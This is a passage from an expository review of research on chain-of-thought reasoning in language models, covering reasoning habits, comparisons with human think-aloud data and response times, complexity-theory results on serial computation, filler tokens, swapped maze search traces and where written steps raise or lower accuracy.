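- **Subgoal setting:** splitting a problem into manageable parts.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the goal.

Researchers trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored similarly low at first, but after identical training Qwen got about 60% right and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often from the start.

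To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed them. They fine-tuned Llama on these solutions before reinforcement learning, and it then matched or outperformed Qwen. Llama stayed at roughly 30–35% when they instead fine-tuned it on empty chains of thought or on meaningless filler as long as the real solutions, so longer text alone was not enough.

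They also fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did just as well as when the solutions had ended in right answers. This makes sense if the examples mainly taught Llama how to search. A player who tries a combination, sees that it gives 280, rejects it as too high and tries another is using a good method even if the final answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning still rewarded only right answers, so Llama could learn which searches succeed.

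After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Qwen later stopped writing whether its attempts were too high and just wrote one attempt after another. The comments had probably stopped helping it get rewards, which is a simpler explanation than a parallel with Vygotsky's view that inner speech becomes abbreviated.

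In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama further pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen and adapted to contain more of the habits, and it again caught up with Qwen. This is good evidence that the habits can come from pretraining text. The experiments don't show that models use the habits as people do, since they tested only two small models on one number game and included no human players.

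### Borrowing from cognitive psychology on purpose

Ebouky and colleagues borrowed from psychology more directly. They started from theories that describe human reasoning as a sequence of separate mental operations, and gave models four "cognitive tools": understanding the question, recalling related problems, examining the answer so far, and backtracking. The model selects which tools to call and when. For each call, a fresh copy of the same model carries out the operation under its own prompt and returns the result.

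With these tools, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, equivalent to an increase from 8 to 13 problems out of 30. On a set of 50 other maths problems, using only the tool for understanding the question raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 52.8% to 79.5%. Different tools worked best for different models, and the tool for recalling related problems hardly helped the smallest Qwen model.

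The design did come from cognitive psychology, as claimed, but it is hard to say how much of the gain did. The set-up also allowed models to write code, and the prompt promised a reward of $1,000,000 for a correct solution. Extra calls to the model might have helped regardless of what the tools were called. Ebouky and colleagues compared their tools with an earlier method that lists such operations in a single prompt. This is more informative than the comparison with no tools, but it still tests how to organise the operations rather than whether people use them.

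### Chains of thought beside human think-aloud records

Direct comparisons with people's own words are rarer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 chains of thought from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that the models also solved. It looked for 28 elements of reasoning taken from cognitive science, such as checking a step or judging whether one knows enough to solve the problem.

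Nearly all the elements appeared in the models' text, but the models used them differently. They usually began building a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas successful attempts by both people and models first identified the relevant features and constraints. The models also monitored themselves less on loosely defined problems. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they said more about what they did or didn't know. The models' steps stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong, so readers can't rely on confused writing as a warning sign.

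Li and colleagues then wrote prompts based on the order of operations in successful attempts. For a dilemma, they told the model to identify the conflicting positions, think of ways to resolve them and trace the consequences of each. These prompts raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas, but made weaker models less accurate.

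Some of these differences could be in what people say rather than how they reason, because people can't report steps that have become automatic, as Ericsson and Simon pointed out.

### Token counts and human thinking time

Another way to compare people with reasoning models is by the length of their reasoning, regardless of its content. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with the time people took on the same problems. The seven tasks included sums in digits and in words, syllogisms, questions about relations between things, judgments about causes, and visual puzzles. Within a task, the average correlation between tokens and human time was 0.57, so one accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Across the task averages, the correlation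 was 0.97, though this is based on only seven points.

The finding led to a debate in letters to the journal. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if the tokens represent useful work, changing their number should change the results. They varied the length of the chain of thought in another model, gpt-oss-120b, on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also used similar numbers of tokens for adding one-digit and two-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models have simply learned from training examples in which harder problems have longer solutions.

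This is strong evidence that the model didn't need most of its steps on these tasks. Steps can still help on harder ones, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained about nine points on harder benchmarks from writing more. But if a model can do a sum without writing any steps, the number of tokens it writes can't measure how much work the answer requires, so "cost of thinking" is a questionable name for that number.

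According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Y. Hu argued in another letter that the steps may act as scaffolding, which shapes the text that follows without representing the computation underneath. Dujmović, also in a letter, compared birds with cars to argue that similar behaviour is no evidence of a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that people and models allocate effort similarly, not that they use the same algorithm, and that people's verbal reports aren't transparent either. The narrower claim about effort avoids Dujmović's objection and most of Y. Hu's, but it doesn't answer Vankov and colleagues, who dispute that the tokens measure effort at all.

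Hu and Wang tested two sizes of gpt-oss at three effort settings and found a similar match with human times at each, which they take as a sign that the match is stable. However, the settings hardly changed the length of the steps on arithmetic, and, as they acknowledge, a stable match means little if the settings failed to change effort. Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more useful. The models used more tokens for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. Carrying a digit slowed people significantly when sums were written in digits but not in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern.

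Hu and Wang also describe an experiment with models trained to imitate the chains of thought of reasoning models. The imitators wrote long steps too, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. This counts against the suggestion that models match people only because they have imitated longer solutions to harder problems.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that human and model effort matched on problems that require choosing the best explanation, even after controlling for question length, which correlated strongly with human time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a match for decisions about moderating online content, but says this is not evidence of a shared algorithm. *Pseudowords as probes*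 (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words, and *Performative Thinking?*, which used models trained from scratch, calls the link between reasoning length and difficulty brittle.

Even where the overall match holds, people and models can differ on individual problems. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same item. People spent less time on wrong answers than on right ones, perhaps because they had given up or trusted their first idea, while models wrote more tokens on wrong answers.

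## Why steps help: extra computation or meaningful content, 2022 to 2026

Written steps might help a model because they let it do more computation before it answers, or because they contain ideas that lead to the answer. Both could be true, and the balance could differ between problems. A token count measures only how much the model wrote, so it can't show how the steps helped.

### Five cups in a row

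Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then the cups in positions 2 and 5, then the cups in positions 1 and 3. A model that writes down the order after each swap will produce something like this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so the thousandth swap is no harder than the first. A model that answers directly must process the whole list of swaps within the network's fixed number of layers.

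The network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in one layer, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and so on, instead of taking the swaps one at a time. Ten rounds would be enough for about 1,000 swaps, and twenty for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't handle a long enough list this way. Some problems avoid this difficulty. To say whether a coin is heads up after many flips, the network can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd, because their order doesn't matter. Swaps do depend on order, and there is no known way to handle a list of any length in a fixed number of rounds.

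Extra passes through the network don't solve this by themselves. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer takes in only the output of the layer below, at the current and earlier positions. More positions let the model do more calculations in parallel, but no chain of calculations in which each step depends on the last can be longer than the number of layers. Written tokens get around that limit because the next pass can start from "B E C D A" instead of the original row.

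### What the theorems prove

Several groups have proved formal versions of this argument. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve linear equations if it writes out the derivation in ordinary notation. A network of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length to answer such problems directly.

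The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it can take. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that for an input of length $n$, a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ adds little computational power, while a number proportional to $n$ adds more. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for cases where the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$. Transformers can then solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of $n$. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

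The proof by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, shows most directly what the steps do. They consider circuits made of simple logic gates, and show that a transformer of fixed depth can do the work of any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens. Leaving out the details of the model's width and precision,

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n)].$$

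Each token in the proof is the output of one gate. To write it, the model looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier values and combines them. The cups table works the same way, with the current order as the stored value.

These proofs that written steps suffice need no unproved assumptions, but the proofs that direct answering fails often do. If the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the input's length, one pass can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. The cups problem belongs to $\mathsf{NC}^1$, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does when we combine swaps in pairs. It is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so one pass could solve it only if the two classes were the same. Computer scientists widely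 believe that the two classes differ, but Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues had to assume it. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples of problems that $\log n$ steps can't solve rely on similar conjectures about what a computer can do with very little memory.

Li and colleagues don't need the conjecture if the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real hardware. One pass then falls into a smaller class, $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which doesn't allow majority votes. Mathematicians have proved that the cups problem lies outside this class, as does the coin problem once the list of flips is long enough.

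All these theorems concern inputs that grow without end, and they describe what some choice of weights could do, not what training will find. Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length. By combining swaps in pairs, a network with a hundred layers might in principle handle more swaps than anyone would ever type. We need experiments to find out whether trained models reach the limit much sooner.

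### Trained models on the cups problem

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five things. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Writing down each intermediate order let models solve the task even with few layers.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from in training, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate order at every position, but didn't feed those predictions back to them as input. These models had the same information to learn from and still did much worse than the ones that wrote steps.

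The newest version of the theory comes from He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and manageable size can reach on inputs of length $n$:

$$\text{ceiling}_n = \max_{C}\ \Pr_x\left[C(x) = y(x)\right],$$

where $C$ stands for such a circuit and $y(x)$ for the right answer to problem $x$. Suppose someone replaces a model's finished chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained. They prove that the model's accuracy can then be no higher than the ceiling, however its developers trained it. For the cups, the ceiling is no better than guessing. This, too, can be true only if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, because otherwise a circuit of fixed depth could solve the problem perfectly. So the conjecture was still in use, and still needed, in September 2026.

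In their experiments, He and colleagues used the 60 orders of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small models that wrote every intermediate order were right every time on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers didn't change this.

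Models that answered directly could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the length by a little under four. Repeatedly combining moves in pairs would eventually handle longer sequences, because doubling the number of rounds squares the number of moves. Training therefore doesn't seem to find everything the theory allows. It also seems to have fallen short with models that wrote only every second intermediate order. They never got beyond guessing, although one pass should easily combine two moves.

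Training also has to teach each step well enough for the model to repeat it many times. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a simplified model that learns to imitate gradient descent, a method of improving an estimate a little at a time. Suppose it trains on $M$ problems with $K$ steps each, and every problem has $D$ unknowns and $L$ examples. For large problems, the model learns the exact procedure, and can continue it past the $K$ steps it was shown, when

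$$\frac{M(K-1)}{D} > \max\left(1, \frac{D}{L}\right).$$

With less training, the error may stay bounded, add up from step to step, or grow exponentially. A chain can therefore go badly wrong even if each step looks nearly right. When there are few examples per problem, showing the model more steps can at first make its long chains worse.

### Links between facts

Writing out the steps can help even when a problem needs only two, which shouldn't strain the network's depth. For example, a model may have read many texts about a composer's birthplace and many about the river in that town, but none that mention both the composer and the river. Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman argued in 2023 that steps help by linking facts that rarely appear together in training. They trained a language model on samples from artificial networks of related variables, each sample containing only some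 of the variables. Going through intermediate variables improved the model's estimates only if closely related variables had tended to appear together. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes their idea as a path through a space of meanings from the question to the answer, and adds that a model may not take the most useful path.

On this account the content of the steps matters, because an irrelevant link doesn't help the model reach the answer. But depth may matter for these problems too. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models handle several steps at once, describes experiments on such two-part questions. Llama-2 models that answered directly could reliably recall the linking fact but often failed to use it. In another experiment, many errors arose because the model found the link too late, and researchers could correct them by copying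 the result from a later layer back into an earlier one. Writing the link down as a token similarly makes it available to earlier layers.

### Wrong examples and rows of dots

Chain-of-thought prompting can work even when the worked examples are wrong. In a paper first released in 2022, Boshi Wang and colleagues rewrote the examples so that the steps were invalid but relevant and in a sensible order. An invalid solution to the tennis-ball problem might add 5 balls to 3 cans to get 8, then add 3 more to get 11. Models kept 80–90% of the performance they had with valid examples. Pan and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that the relevance and order of the steps in an example matter more than their meaning.

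However, the models still wrote coherent steps. The experiment shows that an exemplar can prompt a model to write steps even when much of the exemplar is wrong, much as a pupil who sees a garbled solution may still gather that the teacher wants to see working. It doesn't show that a model can reach right answers when its own steps are incoherent.

Filler dots are a better test because they remove the meaning from what the model itself writes. Dots didn't help Google's models in 2022, but in 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to use them. With dots, the models solved two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. One task was to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero.

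Dots can help here because the model can check each group of three separately. Each dot adds a position where the network can do some of the checking, and the final pass can collect the results. The information is in the activations computed at those positions, not in the dots. He and colleagues describe this as adding width to the computation but not depth, which fits their finding that filler doesn't help with the cups.

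This explains part of the difference from 2022, since the school maths problems that Google used often require one result to work out the next. Li and colleagues explain the earlier failure this way. The rest probably comes from training, since Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to use dots only with specially designed training data. So the prediction from inner speech, that irrelevant words can't replace relevant ones, holds for the cups but not for the groups of three. Merrill, who had also helped prove how much a chain of thought can add, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

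### Search records from the wrong maze

The most surprising results come from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the resulting path. The searches came from A*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the square with the lowest value of

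$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the distance from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The record lists each square as the algorithm adds it to its list of options or finishes with it. A program can therefore check every line of a model's record against the rules of A*, which isn't possible with a chain of thought in ordinary prose.

Models trained on correct records sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid record. This was rare on familiar mazes, where 98% of the right paths followed a valid record. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, 52% of the right paths did.

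Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the search record of a different maze but kept the correct path. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved. All the models trained on mazes of the first kind.

| Model and training data | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
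| Small model, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct records | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped records | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

For the small models, records of the wrong maze were about as useful as correct ones and far better than none. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They take this as a sign that the records need to be consistent rather than correct. Reinforcement learning later raised the accuracy of the model trained on swapped records to 99.5% on familiar mazes, although all the records it produced remained invalid.

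It isn't clear what the swapped records contributed. They may have taught the model general facts about grids, such as which squares are next to each other, or given it more positions to compute in. The model also writes its answer as a long list of moves, one at a time, so it can do some step-by-step computation in the answer itself. The maze results therefore don't contradict the proof by He and colleagues, which covers answers that a model produces in a single pass.

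Valmeekam and colleagues consider the results for Qwen3-8B largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped records raised its accuracy on familiar mazes from 1.3% to 98%. But training on paths alone raised it slightly more, so the swapped records added nothing there. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included mazes, leaving it only the answer format to learn. If so, Qwen is a poor test of whether steps help on familiar mazes. Even so, correct records clearly helped this pretrained model on the long corridors, though not on the caves.

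The length of the records was misleading too, because a long record from one model was a better sign of an unfamiliar problem than of a hard one. On familiar mazes, longer searches led to longer records, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on one unfamiliar kind the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with no maze, just a start and a goal in open space. It solved five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

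Kambhampati and colleagues summarise a similar experiment that Siddhant Bhambri and other members of the group ran with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. The questions were in ordinary language and could be split into smaller parts with checkable answers. Models trained on correct steps often gave a right answer after wrong steps. Models trained on wrong steps paired with right answers did even better. This experiment is closer to normal use than the mazes are, but a pretrained model may answer many such questions directly, in which case wrong steps would do little harm.

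### The case against calling them thoughts

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues argue from these experiments that if answers can improve while the steps stay wrong, any meaning a reader finds in the steps may be a coincidence, left over from the human text in the training data. They conclude that researchers should stop calling the steps thoughts, users should check answers without relying on the steps, and developers should stop giving up accuracy to make the steps readable.

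They also question whether R1-Zero's increasingly long replies showed that it was learning to think for longer. They argue that DeepSeek's method spreads the reward for an answer evenly over all the tokens before it, and that this alone encourages longer replies.

The claim is narrower than the paper's title, which tells readers to "stop anthropomorphizing" the tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens help the model and that some may have a readable meaning. They also exempt requests to other software, such as a calculator, because that software must be able to interpret them.

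In place of thinking, they suggest that the model has learned to write useful additions to its own prompt. For a task $T$, an addition $A$ is useful if

$$P(\text{solves } T \mid T + A) > P(\text{solves } T \mid T),$$

and $A$ doesn't have to make sense to anyone. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog your memory, where it hardly matters what the words are. He thinks the model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval".

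The formula is true of every chain of thought that helps, including a flawless calculation, so it doesn't explain why one addition works and another fails. In the cups problem, the addition has to carry information that the model couldn't have computed in one pass. Kambhampati and colleagues say no theory connects the meaning of the steps to the solution, but the theorems on serial computation come close to being one for problems of this kind. The theorems don't require the information to take a particular form. A model could record "C E B D A" in a private code and do just as well, and He and colleagues stress that their results don't require a chain to be readable or faithful. So Kambhampati and colleagues are right that useful steps needn't be readable, though in problems like this one the steps must still carry the information the model needs.

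### From mazes to large models

Unlike a transformer trained only on search records, a large pretrained model has learned from billions of sentences which statements tend to follow from others, so a correct step should make a correct next step more likely. This is a good reason to doubt that swapped records would work as well for large models, and the results for Qwen3-8B support that doubt.

He and colleagues tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They worded a version of the cups problem as a series of rotations of an object. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved 62% of the problems with four rotations when it wrote a chain of thought, but at most 3% with filler or no chain. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, filler lowered its accuracy by 82 percentage points.

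The competition result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a finished chain of thought usually states the answer, and replacing it with filler deletes the answer along with the working. When the researchers kept the first three-quarters of each chain, the model got 60% of the problems right, and the part they kept already contained the answer in 68% of cases. Putting the sentences in random order made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still find the one with the answer. These models clearly need something in the text, but the tests don't show that they need every step.

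The strongest models are harder to test because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw chains of thought. All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was much more dismissive of the critics, and put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when he spoke of papers from the previous summer. He was referring specifically to earlier work by Apple researchers, who had found that reasoning models collapsed on some simple puzzles. He called those results wrong and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he didn't mention the maze experiments.

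Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and invited people to read the chain of thought behind its May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But OpenAI had published a summary that two human experts wrote with the help of another model, and a summary can't show how the original tokens worked.

His reply is a good answer to people who think reasoning models can't solve hard problems, but Kambhampati isn't one of them. He told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times". The success makes it less plausible that the chain is mere mumbling, since a long proof has many steps that depend on one another, and a model that can't fit them all into one pass has to store intermediate results somewhere. But the success doesn't show whether the model stores them in the sentences a mathematician would read.

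### Steps without words

If the benefit comes from feeding results back into the network, it shouldn't depend on language. A model normally reduces its final activations, a list of thousands of numbers, to a single token before the next pass. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to skip this reduction and take the full list as its next input. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model can become more accurate when its steps don't have to be words. The numbers may also hold more information than a word can. He and Tang (2025) write in *Learning to Ponder* that Hao and colleagues' work indicates this kind of reasoning can come to resemble a search that explores several routes at once, even though no one taught the model to search this way.

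Other researchers have a model run the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. All these methods have the same limit as direct answering if the number of wordless steps is fixed. As He and colleagues point out, the steps can replace a written chain on problems like the cups only if their number grows with the problem.

He and Tang's own method leaves the language model unchanged. They compare its activations after a prompt to think step by step with those after a prompt to answer directly, and take the difference as a direction. Before each token, a small added network either pushes the model's activations further in that direction or stops. He and Tang report 30–50% fewer tokens on maths and science questions, with equal or better accuracy. In the basic version, however, every push is in the same direction, so several pushes amount to one larger push, and the model still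 writes tokens afterwards. This looks more like adjusting the model's state than producing a chain of intermediate results.

Hao and colleagues' method passes results from one step to the next, as the cups table does. But each result is a list of activations, which a reader cannot check, whereas even the abbreviated inner speech that Vygotsky described consists of words.

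## Where written steps raise accuracy and where they lower it, 2022 to 2026

If written steps help by carrying intermediate results forward, they should help most on problems with many such results and hardly at all on problems with none. But the theorems don't show how common each kind is among the tasks people give models. To find out, Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected other researchers' results and then ran their own tests in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024).

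### Mathematics, logic and everything else

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Even this small difference may overstate the benefit of the steps, because writing them takes more computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fairer test would give direct answering the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

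Their own tests covered 14 models and 20 datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of the models in each category.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

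"Soft reasoning" means questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as working out who committed a murder in a short story. The effect on these questions varied by model, which the average does not show. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 8 points, while a small Qwen model lost 5. The paper's subtitle, that steps help "mainly on math and symbolic reasoning", describes the average model of 2024 better than the best ones.

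Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from questions that involve mathematics. Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. Business questions benefited, for example, because many of them involve calculations. The split is crude because the model itself writes many of the equals signs, but it does separate questions that led to a calculation from those that didn't.

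Sprague and colleagues also asked whether written steps help more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. Suppose Courtney says there were 48 people at an event, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short computer program, then either answer immediately, work through the program in writing, or have a computer run it. For many datasets and models, having a plan did not account for most of the gain from written steps. Working through the plan in writing helped more, especially in mathematics, and running the program usually helped even more. The researchers therefore call chain-of-thought prompting a "poor (but universal) approximation" to software that solves such problems exactly.

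Writing out the steps doesn't always raise accuracy on questions that take several steps to answer. It brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking several facts. Sprague and colleagues suggest that written steps help only when carrying them out takes substantial tracking and computation.

### Asking for steps and training models to write them

Sprague and colleagues tested models that they could switch between writing steps and answering directly. By 2025 many models wrote steps without being asked, so whether asking for steps helped had become a separate question from whether the steps themselves helped. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the effect of asking in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). Asking models without special training in reasoning to think step by step generally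 raised their average score a little, but it also led to mistakes on some questions that they otherwise got right. For reasoning models, it improved accuracy little or not at all and made replies slower.

The "decreasing value" in the title refers to the request for steps. A reasoning model writes steps whether or not it is asked, so testing it with and without the request tells us almost nothing about what the steps contribute. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary version of the same model is more informative. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple made this comparison in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave both versions the same total number of tokens, which the ordinary version could use for more attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The two versions did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. The reasoning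 versions did better on the harder AIME problems of 2024, and their lead was larger on those of 2025.

The widening gap could mean that training in reasoning matters more on harder problems. But people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data, which would have helped the ordinary models too.

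### Trick questions

Dual-process theory suggests that steps might also help by giving a model the chance to reject a tempting wrong answer, as System 2 is supposed to do for people. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested this with 150 new problems modelled on the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model must say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59.

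They gave these problems to a series of OpenAI models, later adding GPT-4, and to 455 people. The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. Tempting wrong answers became common only once models were capable enough to parse the question.

| | Right | Tempting but wrong | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (late version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
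| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

When told to use algebra, GPT-3 wrote steps every time and gave far fewer of the tempting wrong answers. This fits the theory, but GPT-3 replaced more of those answers with other wrong answers than with correct ones. The instruction also named a method, so the steps may not explain all of the improvement.

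GPT-4 fits the theory less well, since it was right 88% of the time without steps. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute this to a well-developed intuition, and show that GPT-3 could acquire something similar from examples. After seven solved problems about doubling, GPT-3's accuracy on new ones rose from 12% to 92%. But the answer to such a problem is always the total time minus one unit, so the model could have learned to subtract one without reasoning about doubling. GPT-4 may have done well because it had seen many of these puzzles in training.

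Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the result on the other test, which used questions containing a false assumption. In the classic example, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", the false assumption is that the Ark was Moses's rather than Noah's. GPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88% of a varied set of 50 such questions, usually without writing steps, while people identified it in 26%. A direct answer from a good model is therefore a poor analogue of System 1, if System 1 means the process that produces errors on trick questions. The result is closer to Bago and De Neys's finding that many people had the right answer before they had time to deliberate.

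### Three tasks where thinking in words hurts people and models

If written steps work in models as verbal thinking does in people, they should also hurt performance on tasks where verbal thinking makes people do worse. This is a stricter test of the comparison than arithmetic, because almost any account of the steps predicts that they help with arithmetic. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted for the models of the time six tasks on which psychologists had found such harm. On three of them, most models did clearly worse with written steps.

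| | Made-up words, direct | Made-up words, steps | Faces, direct | Faces, steps | Passes to learn a list, direct | Passes to learn a list, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

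An artificial grammar can be drawn as a map of junctions joined by one-way streets, each marked with a letter. Following the streets and writing down their letters produces a valid made-up word. People who have seen enough valid words can often recognise new ones without being able to say how. In a 1993 experiment by Marte Fallshore and Jonathan Schooler, people who had to put their thinking into words did worse. Telling people to look for rules also hurt their performance in some other studies, but not in all of them.

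Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars and 4,400 problems. Each problem gave the model 15 valid words and asked whether a new one followed the same pattern. Half of the new words were valid and the rest had one letter changed, so guessing gets 50%. GPT-4o lost most of its advantage over chance when it wrote steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the eight models tested both with and without steps that did not do worse with them, but it did worse under both conditions than Claude 3 Opus did when answering directly.

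Liu and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1-preview, which always writes steps, with GPT-4o answering directly on the same 440 problems. o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 94.0%. Because the two models differ in more than their steps, the drop in GPT-4o's own accuracy when it writes steps is better evidence. Tree of Thoughts hardly helped GPT-4o, raising its score from 62.5% with an ordinary chain of thought to 64.6%.

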